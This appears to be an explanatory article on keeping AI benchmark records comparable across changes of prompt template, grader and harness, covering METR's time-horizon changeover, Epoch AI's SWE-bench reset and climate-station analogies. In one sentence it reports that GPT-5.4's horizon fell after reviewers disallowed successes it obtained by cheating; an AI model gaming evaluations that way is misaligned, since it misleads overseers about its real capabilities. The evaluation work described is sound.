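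Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, seem to find the opposite. In their tests of eight open models on 52 tasks, written answers were more sensitive to layout than probabilities were. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probabilities. But they graded the written answers by exact match, which is also a rigid rule. Both results are compatible with the view that a template does most harm when its answers are no longer in a form the grader accepts. If so, evaluators should make sure the grader can read answers in any reasonable form before changing the template. A judge model is one way to do this, though *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that the judge has its own prompt, and that its sensitivity to that prompt needs measuring too.

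Better grading doesn't make every answer stable. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all 12 templates. All the templates led to the same verdict on only 52% of the questions. The totals were steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Some of its prompt edits, such as typos, damage the question itself, which a new template would not do. Two kinds of edit are closer to a template change. Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, and augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. The table shows the drop from the original prompt to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

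| Model | Padding (points) | Augmentation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 14.8 |

These figures somewhat overstate the effect of a typical change, because the worst of several variants will usually look bad partly by chance, and Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once. Even so, the models clearly differ in which edits affect them. Padding hurt GPT-5's results less than Claude's, while augmentation hurt them more.

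In more recent results, changing the prompt mostly had little effect on the strongest models' scores. *CombEval* (2026), a benchmark of counting problems, compares its original prompts with rewritten versions. Each model's accuracy was similar on both, and when GPT-5.5 had to solve both versions of a problem to get credit, its score fell by 0.76%. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lost more on this stricter count. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed every equivalence test between three prompts for the American law school admission test, with a margin of ±2 points. But both scored around 98%, which left little room for a better prompt to help.

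Models of similar ability can still react differently to a prompt change. On a set of hard mathematics problems, *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports 89.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 88.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 when they could reason freely, but the two diverged sharply when the prompt restricted the format of their answers. Model size doesn't reliably predict the reaction either. When Li and colleagues repeated four of their setups with larger Qwen and Yi models, the range of scores on XSTest shrank from 35 points to 7 for Qwen and from 14 to 2 for Yi. On TruthfulQA, the range grew from 49 points to 63 for Qwen and from 22 to 28 for Yi.

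The best current models are probably much less sensitive to the prompt template than those of 2023, with exceptions that are hard to predict. An overlap that includes only current models might therefore show a shift close to zero, and the evaluator might then join the old and new scores without a correction, even though the older models in the record could have shifted by 10 points or more. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports that when more structured prompts replaced HELM's standard ones, smaller open models gained the most and OpenAI's o3 Mini gained little. If only the newer models in a record had received the better prompts, part of their lead would have come from the prompts.

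### Offsets and reruns

The remedy that needs the fewest runs is one offset per template, which the evaluator estimates from a few models and applies to all. This can fail badly. Mizrahi and colleagues list the average effect of changing "excludes" to "lacks" on each of 16 open models, and these effects have a mean of +3 points and a standard deviation of 15. The prediction interval for a seventeenth model would run from −30 to +36 points, so the offset would be worthless for that model. Current models would probably give a much narrower interval, but the evaluator has to measure that interval before relying on it.

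An offset for each model avoids this problem, but measuring it means running the model with the new template. A full run gives the new score directly, so the offset is useful only if the evaluator reruns just part of the benchmark. Suppose a model scored 60% on 10,000 questions under the old template, and the evaluator reruns it on a random 1,000 of them with the new one. If the outcome changes on 15% of those questions, adding the measured shift to the old score estimates the new score with a margin of error of a little over 2 points, compared with almost 3 points using the 1,000 new results alone. The partial rerun takes much less computing than a full run, but the model still has to be available.

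Rerunning every model on every question removes the break, at least for models that still exist, because the new scores all share one template. They still depend on that template, though. In the HELM experiment, giving all six models their best-performing prompt changed the ranking on five of seven benchmarks. The old and new rankings were each consistent, and a full rerun can't show which better reflects the models' abilities.

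### Averaging over many wordings

Mizrahi and colleagues propose to stop relying on one template. If *a*(*m*, *w*) is the accuracy of model *m* with wording *w*, its average score over *k* wordings is

score(*m*) = [*a*(*m*, *w*₁) + … + *a*(*m*, *w*ₖ)] / *k*

A score from a single template is the share of questions a model gets right with one wording, while the average over *k* templates estimates the share it gets right across the population of wordings they were sampled from. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average to developers who want to describe a model in general. They recommend the maximum to someone building a product around one fixed prompt, who can search for the wording that suits the model. The two measures can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B had the highest maximum of all the models, 74%, but their averages were only 17% and 15%.

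For a benchmark's record, the main benefit of averaging over many wordings is that a change of wording shifts scores much less. If an evaluator replaces one of 20 wordings with another that scores 10 points higher, the average rises by half a point. Suppose instead that the evaluator replaces all 20, and that a model's accuracy varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of 20 has a standard error of 5/√20, or 1.1 points, and the difference between two independent sets of 20 has a standard error of 1.6 points. Switching from one random template to another would have a standard error of 7.1 points. Averaging therefore replaces an unknown break with a small random error of known size, which evaluators can estimate without an overlap.

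That reasoning holds only if both sets come from the same population, and evaluators have to decide what belongs in it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires the variants to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method, so that they all measure the same thing. Averaging then reduces the effect of wording but not that of the scoring method. By this standard, the bare question and the step-by-step prompt in *SafetyRepro* don't belong in one average. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines the population more broadly and treats plain and step-by-step prompts as samples from one universe of common strategies. Either choice is defensible, but the scores would mean different things, and an evaluator who moved from the narrow population to the broad one would create a new break.

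Testing a model on 100 templates normally takes 100 runs. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) presents a method that needs less computation because it tests only some combinations of question and template and estimates the rest from those results. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates with the computation of two ordinary runs. An evaluator can also use the distribution to report the median, which is less affected than the mean by a single terrible wording. If a model scores 80% with 19 templates and zero with the twentieth, its mean is 76% and its median is 80%.

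An average score across paraphrases can also penalize a model for failing on wordings that nobody would use in practice, and it is not comparable with the single-template scores already in the record. Mizrahi and colleagues tested four older OpenAI models and found that the benchmark's original wording scored higher than the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. The model davinci scored an average of 21 points higher with the original prompts. A benchmark that switched to averaging would therefore probably show a decline, even if its models were no worse.

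The evaluator can prevent this misreading by keeping the old template in the set and publishing its score separately. Each new model then has a score in the old series and a score in the new one, and the difference between them is an overlap for that model. Older models get an average across the set only if someone can still run them.

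## Moving a whole harness: METR's and Epoch AI's changeovers

Evaluators sometimes replace most of a harness at once, rather than just the grader or template. METR did this in January 2026 with its time horizons, one of the best-known records of AI progress. It changed both the tasks and the software that runs them, and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It also ran several models on setups that combined old and new parts, so readers can separate the effect of the tasks from that of the software.

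### What a time horizon is

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they take a skilled person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. To find a task's length, METR usually pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. Agents tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve that falls as length increases:

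success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, β determines how steeply the curve falls, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is one half. If *h* is one hour and β is 1, the agent should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon describes how long the tasks take people, and the agent may finish much sooner.

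A horizon therefore depends on the agent's successes and failures, the human times and the fitted curve. The January changeover affected the first two, and a correction in March affected the curve.

### What METR changed

The old suite had 170 tasks and the new one has 228. METR removed 15 of the old tasks, revised 53, kept 102 unchanged and added 73 new ones. The tasks it revised or removed mostly had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or shortcuts that let an agent pass without doing the work. For 13 of the revised tasks, METR changed only the human time, which can move an agent's horizon even if all its results stay the same.

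Few of METR's tasks were still difficult for strong models, so METR raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for the best models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimated times for the rest.

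METR switched from Vivaria, software it had built for itself in 2023, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. The agents' scaffolds and prompts differed slightly between the two systems.

METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. It left out models that were no longer available and a few that had been too far behind the best of their time to affect the trend. It also left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed a substantially different scaffold. METR lists old and new horizons for seven models.

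| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

### Separating the tasks from the software

Five models attempted the old tasks under both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of them also attempted the new tasks under both. For those three, METR has a time horizon in minutes for every combination of task set and software.

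| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

o3's horizon rose by 27% from the first column to the last, from 94 to 119 minutes. How this rise divides between the software and the tasks depends on which is changed first. Changing the software first lowers the horizon by 17%, to 78 minutes, and the new tasks then raise it by 53%. Changing the tasks first raises it by 23%, to 116 minutes, and the new software then adds 3%. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale gives −8% for the software and +37% for the tasks.

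The software effect measured on the old tasks would have been a poor correction for results on the new ones. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was about a sixth lower under Inspect than under Vivaria. An evaluator with only that comparison would have raised the new Inspect result from 119 minutes to 143 to put it on Vivaria's scale. The actual Vivaria result on the new tasks was 116 minutes, so the corrected figure would have been off by 27 minutes, compared with 3 for the uncorrected one.

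Chance may explain why the software effect disappeared, since METR names random variation between runs as one of the two main causes of the changed estimates. Alternatively, o3 may have done better under Vivaria on some of the tasks that METR then repaired or removed.

METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. This is clearly true for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon barely moved, and probably for o3. It is less clear for GPT-4o, whose horizon fell from 9.2 to 5 minutes. By the same averaging, the software and the tasks contributed equally to that fall. But METR rounds the results for the new tasks to whole minutes, so the software effect on those tasks could be anywhere from zero to a 31% drop.

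### Two of five models did better under Vivaria

METR also ran a more sensitive test, comparing each model's success rate task by task on the old suite. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, while the other three showed no significant difference. If the software made no difference to any model, five independent tests at the 5% level would produce two or more significant differences only about 2% of the time. METR takes the result as reasonable evidence that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts, though it doesn't know why Vivaria's suited them better.

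METR also tested each task separately, averaging over the models. Scores were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant for only three tasks. METR examined the outliers and found nothing systematic.

A significant difference in success rates doesn't always come with a large change in the horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third under Inspect, from 122 to 164 minutes, but its paired test was not significant. The drop in o3's horizon was smaller, yet its test was significant. A few long tasks can move a horizon a lot while barely changing the average success rate.

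All the horizons under Inspect were within the confidence intervals of those under Vivaria, but METR warns against reading much into this. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples of task families, tasks and runs from the data and refits the curve. They are too wide for this comparison because they include noise from the choice of tasks, which is irrelevant when both systems run the same ones. Claude Opus 4.5's interval under Vivaria ran from 104 to 1,285 minutes, so almost any result would have fallen inside it. To show that the systems agree, METR would need an equivalence test on the difference between them.

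The five comparisons are also too few to convert another model's result. Switching to Inspect multiplied the five models' horizons by 0.65, 1.05, 0.83, 1.34 and 0.93. The geometric mean is a 6% reduction, but the 95% prediction interval for a sixth model runs from 0.41 to 2.1. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, had a horizon of 114 minutes under the old setup, and METR did not re-estimate it in January. Based on that interval, its horizon on the same tasks under Inspect could have been anywhere from 47 minutes to 4 hours. Some of that range is noise between runs, which repeated runs would reduce.

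### How the trend became steeper

For models released since 2023, the doubling time for horizons fell from 165 days under the old setup to 131 under the new one. METR describes this as 20% faster progress. Measured in doublings per year, the increase is 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8.

METR attributes the change to lower estimates for older models and higher ones for recent models. The trend is a straight line through the horizons on a logarithmic scale, so only the ratios between them affect its slope. With just two models, the doubling time would be

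doubling time = days between releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were released 986 days apart. Their old horizons, 5.4 and 289 minutes, are 5.7 doublings apart, which gives a doubling time of 172 days. Their new horizons, 3.5 and 320 minutes, are 6.5 doublings apart, which gives 151 days. About four fifths of the difference comes from GPT-4, whose horizon fell by less than two minutes, and one fifth from Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon rose by 31 minutes. If the new setup had instead reduced both horizons by 35%, they would still be 5.7 doublings apart and the doubling time would have stayed at 172 days.

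GPT-4's horizon may also be in a range where small changes have large effects. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes. It found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

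Suppose, for example, that a model's success rate falls only from 54% on 2-minute tasks to 46% on 30-minute tasks, which puts its 50% horizon at about 8 minutes. If a new harness lowers every success rate by 3 points, the horizon drops by almost two thirds, to about 3 minutes. If the success rate had fallen by 40 points over the same range, the same 3-point loss would have shortened the horizon by only 18%. The drop in GPT-4's horizon from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes may therefore reflect a small change in its performance under the new setup.

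The new doubling time of 131 days is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, although the two suites share many tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It considers the new suite better and accepts "this slight change in the quantity being estimated", so the difference between the two doubling times need not mean that either is wrong.

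Some readers treated the changeover as news about AI itself. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary, said the most relevant news was that METR's estimates of progress "have gotten a lot faster". It compared a current rate of about tenfold growth a year with METR's older doubling time of seven months, which is a little over threefold a year. This contrast comes from looking at a later period and would have appeared without any changeover. The seven months describes the whole period since 2019, and METR's estimate for that period did not change. For models since 2024, the old setup already gave a doubling time of 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year. The new setup gives 89 days, or about 17-fold.

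### Joining old estimates to new ones

METR did not re-estimate any model from before 2023, so it could not recalculate the full trend. Instead, it fitted one line through the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the new estimates for later models. The doubling time was still 196 days, though the line fitted the points slightly less well.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three earliest points are identical in both trends, and points at the end of a line influence its slope most. METR did not correct those points, although estimates fell by 35% and 57% for the two versions of GPT-4, the closest models with both old and new estimates.

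The full trend contains between 12 and 13 doublings. If the new setup had halved the earliest horizons, it would have added one more doubling and, by a rough calculation, shortened the doubling time to about 180 days. The real effect may well have been smaller, because all the added tasks come from HCAST, whose tasks are mostly too hard for models as weak as GPT-2, and a few more failures on tasks that are far too hard for a model barely change its curve.

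The new series includes Vivaria results for two models, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview. METR ran them on the new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew them, and never ran them under Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect changed the horizons of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new tasks by 3% or less, but lowered GPT-4o's by about a sixth. If GPT-4 had responded in the same way, its horizon under Inspect would have been about 3 minutes instead of 3.5.

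METR labels the joined points on its chart and publishes the data for both versions, so anyone who disagrees with the join can fit the trend without the first three models.

### A correction that needed no reruns

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The procedure had penalized steep slopes (regularization), which made every curve slightly too shallow. The mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones.

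The effects are opposite because a strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only at much longer ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. With β at 1, its curve reaches 50% at 8 hours. With β at 0.9, the curve falls more slowly and reaches 50% at 9.3 hours, which is 17% longer. For a weak model that completes 20% of 20-minute tasks, the 50% point is at shorter tasks, and the shallower curve moves it from 5 minutes to 4.3.

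The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The mistake had exaggerated the gap between weak and strong models, which made the trend look somewhat steeper. The doubling times that METR published in January predate the correction.

METR had stored every success and failure, so it could refit the curves without rerunning any agents, much as an evaluator can regrade stored answers. It could therefore correct the results for withdrawn models as easily as for current ones, and the correction left no break in the record.

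Refitting can change a strong model's horizon considerably, because so few tasks are long enough to show where it starts to fail. When METR's analyst replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results had improved, because the fitted curve became much steeper. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the same model's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7.

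The doubling time is less sensitive to such choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR estimates the time people need for tasks. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected when all the horizons move in the same direction by similar proportions. By contrast, the January changeover, which included new tasks and new runs, shortened the doubling time measured from 2023 onward by 21%.

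### METR's record after March

By May 2026, the best models were again too strong for the suite. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Decisions about individual runs also became more important. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.4's horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when human reviewers at METR disallowed successes it had obtained by cheating. That drop is larger than any change in the crossed table.

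METR published another major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. It added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the human times are mostly estimates and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

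The new figure looks like an acceleration compared with January's 131 days for models since 2023, but a slowdown compared with January's 89 days for models since 2024. Neither comparison is sound unless the periods match and the same models have results on both sets of tasks.

### Epoch AI's fresh start

Epoch AI handled its changeover differently. It runs SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in real software projects, with its own harness. Its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, includes a log of every version. On February 12, 2026, version 2.0.0 brought major upgrades to the scaffold, the agents' environments and the limits on how much text the agents can process. Epoch AI re-evaluated key models, and their performance improved significantly. The default graph now includes only results from version 2.0.0 onwards.

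The re-evaluations measured the combined effect of the three upgrades. To separate the effects, as METR's crossed table does, Epoch AI would have had to run each model under all eight combinations of old and new scaffold, environment and limits. Converting old scores requires only the combined effect, but that effect would have to be similar for every model. Epoch AI had earlier found that switching the scaffold alone changed scores on this benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and that weaker models were especially sensitive.

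By starting a new graph, Epoch AI keeps its points comparable without having to guess how much each untested model would have gained. Brandsma similarly concluded that climatologists should not treat the Dutch weather stations as one continuous series. Epoch AI's record is now shorter, because its default graph omits models that nobody re-evaluated. METR kept a trend from 2019 but left three of its points uncorrected. Epoch AI's choice seems better for a reader who mainly wants to compare current models.

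Three smaller updates followed, up to version 2.0.3 on March 6. Epoch AI did not expect any of them to affect existing scores. Version 2.0.2 added editing and command tools for OpenAI models released after GPT-5.1, but Epoch AI had not yet evaluated any model that would use them, so the existing scores stayed valid. However, these later models now have tools that earlier OpenAI models lacked, so part of any gain over the earlier models could come from the tools. A log that records only whether old scores change would not show this kind of break.

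The current setup also leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on Epoch AI's systems. This could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but the real effect is probably far smaller. On the benchmark developers' own leaderboard, GPT-5 Mini scores 59.9% with the 16 tasks and would score 59.8% without them. Epoch AI also now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed", and had previously estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors. An overlap between two harnesses would not reveal these errors, because both harnesses use the same tasks.

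### Whether to freeze the harness

Never changing the harness would avoid all these breaks, but OpenAI argues that it can understate what newer models can do. An agent on a long task eventually accumulates more text than the model can take in at once. Some harnesses use compaction, which condenses the earlier steps and keeps what the agent still needs. GPT-5.5 performed better with compaction in OpenAI's tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, so an older harness without it would have understated the model's ability.

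Token limits can have the same effect. OpenAI cites an evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the token budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. A budget that was ample for 2024 models could therefore limit the performance of 2026 models.

This failure to bring out a model's full ability, known as under-elicitation, distorts the trend as well as single scores. In a hypothetical example, an early model scores 40% with either a simple harness or an advanced one, because it stops before the advanced features matter. A later model scores 60% with the simple harness and 75% with the advanced one. An evaluator who stays with the simple harness records a gain of 20 points, while the advanced one would show 35. The frozen harness produces a record with no break, but that record misses a growing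 part of what the models can do.

OpenAI has an interest in this argument because OpenAI asks evaluators to test its models at least once with Codex, its own coding product. But the token result came from a government institute, and the reasoning applies to any developer's models.

The usual reply is that tailoring a harness to each model makes the models hard to compare. Epoch AI warns of hill-climbing, in which evaluators keep adjusting the setup until the score on that test rises. A model whose harness was tuned for three weeks may then beat a better model whose harness was tuned for an afternoon. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher with OpenAI's own harness than with the standard one. The higher score may be the better guide to what the model can do with a suitable setup, but it is a poor basis for ranking the model against rivals that had only the standard harness.

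The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Epoch AI recommends a standardized scaffold for comparing models and a leading product such as Claude Code for testing the limits of current ability. OpenAI likewise recommends fixed tasks, scoring and budgets for comparisons, with either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand. OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as a good example because METR re-evaluated models after changing its setup.

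METR takes a middle course by adjusting one of a few existing scaffolds to each model on a separate set of practice tasks. This limits hill-climbing, because gains that depend on the peculiarities of the practice tasks are unlikely to carry over to the evaluation tasks. The resulting trend includes improvements in scaffolds as well as in models, since a 2026 model may run in a scaffold that did not exist in 2023. It is therefore appropriate for tracking what AI agents can do at a given date, but it overstates how much the models alone have improved.

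Some upgrades need less retesting than others. If an evaluator raises a token limit, the stored transcripts show which runs reached the old limit. An agent that always finished well below it would probably get the same score under the new one, so the evaluator could rerun only the models that ran out of tokens. Epoch AI's scaffold is an exception because it tells the agent after every turn how much of its token budget remains. An agent that knows it has more tokens may work differently from the first step, even if it would never have reached the old limit.

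## When the old setup or the old model is gone

An overlap requires running the old setup, which is sometimes impossible. Climatologists can then rebuild the lost instrument and run the replica beside the current one, or compare the affected record with those of neighbouring stations. Evaluators can use versions of both methods.

### A rebuilt thermometer screen

In the late 19th century, many stations in western and south-western Europe kept their thermometers in a Montsouris (French) screen, which had a roof but was open to the north and underneath. Sunlight reflected from the ground could reach the thermometers by day, and they lost heat more easily at night than they would have in a closed box. The Stevenson screen, the slatted white box that replaced it, reduces both effects, so the old maxima are too high by modern standards and the old minima slightly too low.

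Madrid changed to Stevenson screens in 1893, and Spain's other stations mostly did so in the 1910s. Brunet, Asin and colleagues (2011) measured the effect of the change about 90 years later, in *The minimization of the screen bias from ancient Western Mediterranean air temperature*. Their project rebuilt the old Montsouris screen from publications of 1857, 1893 and 1903. In spring 2003 it set up one replica at A Coruña, on the Atlantic coast, and another at Murcia, in the dry south-east, each close to a Stevenson screen. Both screens at each site held identical electronic sensors at the same height, so any difference between their readings came from the screens.

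More than five years of daily pairs confirmed the expected pattern. Maxima under the old screen averaged about 1 °C higher over the year, with a larger difference in summer than in winter. Minima were about 0.2 °C lower all year round. The old maxima exceeded the new ones by more than 1 °C on 77% of days at Murcia but only 35% at A Coruña. An error of this size in the maxima at the start of a climate record would hide about 1 °C of later warming.

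The correction for maxima varies from day to day. Brunet and colleagues predict it from the day's maximum temperature *T* and the range *R* between its maximum and minimum, both as read under the old screen:

correction = *a* + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*R*² + *b*₃*R*³ + *c*₁*T* + *c*₂*T*²

The coefficients *b*₁, *c*₁ and *c*₂ change with the season. On a day with a maximum of 20 °C and a range of 10 °C, for example, the formula subtracts 1.04 °C in late January, 1.39 °C in late April and 0.93 °C in late October. Sunshine also affects the difference between the screens, but the formula leaves it out because few stations have reliable sunshine records from that time, whereas observers recorded maxima and minima every day. Using other variables would also limit later research. For example, if climatologists used cloud records to correct temperatures, nobody could use the corrected temperatures to study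 how clouds affect them.

The formula explained 52% of the variation in the daily differences during the five years used to fit it, and 39% in 2008, which the researchers held back for testing. It left a typical error of 0.26 °C at Murcia and 0.42 °C at A Coruña. A simple monthly correction would have left 0.28 and 0.45 °C, so the more complex formula was only slightly better. For minimum temperatures, the researchers recommend a constant or monthly correction, because the formula explained none of the variation at A Coruña and little at Murcia.

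### From two gardens to other stations

The experiment meets one condition of the overlap rule unusually well. Murcia's old record covers almost 18,000 days between 1863 and 1911, and only 11 of them had a maximum outside the range recorded with the replica. The correction therefore involves little extrapolation, although the replica ran a century later and for only a few years.

Extending the correction to other stations is riskier. Brunet and colleagues fitted one formula to both sites and are confident that it applies to stations with similar climates, though they warn that it may remove only part of the error. They had no third replica to test this on. The shared formula explained 30% of the variation at A Coruña, compared with 39% for a formula fitted to that site alone. As with the five AI models and the sixth, two sites give almost no statistical basis for estimating how far a third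 might differ.

Older comparisons provide better support. Meteorologists ran the two kinds of screen together in Berlin, Hamburg, Paris and Pavlovsk, Russia, mostly between the 1880s and 1912. The Montsouris screen gave higher maxima there too, by 0.7 to 1.1 °C in summer and 0.1 to 0.3 °C in winter. The direction of the error is therefore well established across Europe, but its exact size at a particular Spanish station is less certain.

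WMO calls this method "paired observations", and Street and colleagues list its practical weaknesses. A service has to find original sensors, keep them working, and reproduce the old configuration, the observing routine and even the surrounding buildings and plants. If the old station relied on a human observer, a replica may be completely impractical. Rebuilding many stations may also cost too much, so a service will often apply one replica's correction to many similar sites.

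The Spanish replicas had modern sensors in both screens, so there was no need to find old ones. This isolates the effect of the screen but leaves out any error from the old thermometers or the people who read them. The replicas were also new, whereas a screen in 1900 might have had years of dirt and worn paint, like the one at Vernon before 1991.

### Finding the break from neighbouring stations

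If nobody can rebuild the old setup, climatologists use relative homogenization, which subtracts a neighbouring station's record from the suspect one. Nearby stations have much the same weather, so subtraction removes most of it and a break shows up as a jump in the difference. In this invented example, station A changed its screen after the third year, and the figures are yearly averages in °C.

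| Year | A | B | C | A − B | A − C | B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 9.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 10.1 | −1.1 | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 10.8 | 9.3 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 11.7 | 10.2 | −1.4 | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 9.8 | −1.4 | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 12.0 | 10.4 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +1.6 |
| Change in the three-year mean | +0.07 | +0.47 | +0.50 | −0.40 | −0.43 | −0.03 |

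Station A's average hardly changed, so its record looks unremarkable. But A's differences from B and C both fell by about 0.4 °C, while the difference between B and C stayed the same. The break must therefore be at A, and adding 0.4 °C to its later readings puts them on the old scale. The corrected record shows that A warmed by almost 0.5 °C, in line with its neighbours. With only A and B, a climatologist would have seen the jump but could not have told which station caused it.

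Street and colleagues ask for at least three to five neighbours in a similar climate. For temperature these can be 20 to 30 km away, but for precipitation they should be within a few kilometres. The method needs about 25 years of daily data before the change and five after it. It gives good estimates for monthly and yearly temperatures, but the errors are larger for single days and largest for extremes.

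The neighbours also have to stay the same while the suspect station changes. If B and C had replaced their screens in the same year as A, all three records would have dropped together, and comparing them would not have revealed the change. In much of Spain, most stations changed screens within a few years of each other, which is why Brunet and colleagues needed replicas.

### What evaluators can rebuild

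An evaluator who has saved a harness can copy it exactly, which no carpenter can do with a wooden screen from 1900. The copy has to include the code, the prompts, the settings and the containers, which are packages that hold a program and the other software it needs. It will still fail if the harness relied on something outside those files, such as a website, a hosting company or a judge model on a company's servers.

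In AI evaluation, the model being measured can also survive. If its developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, anyone with enough computing power can run it again years later. Climatologists can't measure the air of 1900 again, so they can only compare a replica of an old thermometer screen with a newer screen in present-day weather. An evaluator's options depend on whether the old setup and the old model still exist.

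| | Old harness survives | Old harness is lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model survives** | Run a full overlap at any time | Rerun the old model under the new harness |
| **Old model is gone** | Measure the shift on other models and predict this one's | Estimate from other benchmarks |

Losing the old harness does little harm if the old model is still available, because a rerun puts that model directly on the new scale. Losing the model is more serious. If only the grader has changed, an evaluator can regrade the model's stored answers. After any other change, the evaluator has to infer a correction from other models, roughly as the Spanish researchers had to infer a correction for old weather from new weather. Their job was arguably easier, because most of the old days at Murcia resembled days in the experiment, while a 2023 model may differ from every model still running.

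### What developers have promised

Most leading commercial models have unpublished weights, so their developers decide whether anyone can run them. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi welcomes the promise but sees a risk in tying it to the company's lifetime, and suggests that Anthropic also arrange for others to take over the weights if necessary.

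Evaluators can lose access to a model even when its developer preserves it. In *Model deprecations*, a page for its customers, Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point" but gives no date. The obstacle is cost, which Anthropic says rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it keeps running.

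Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the model retired on January 5, 2026, and was the first to go through the company's full retirement process. Anthropic made an exception and did not shut it down completely, partly because it was popular. The Decoder notes that Anthropic has made no similar commitment for future models.

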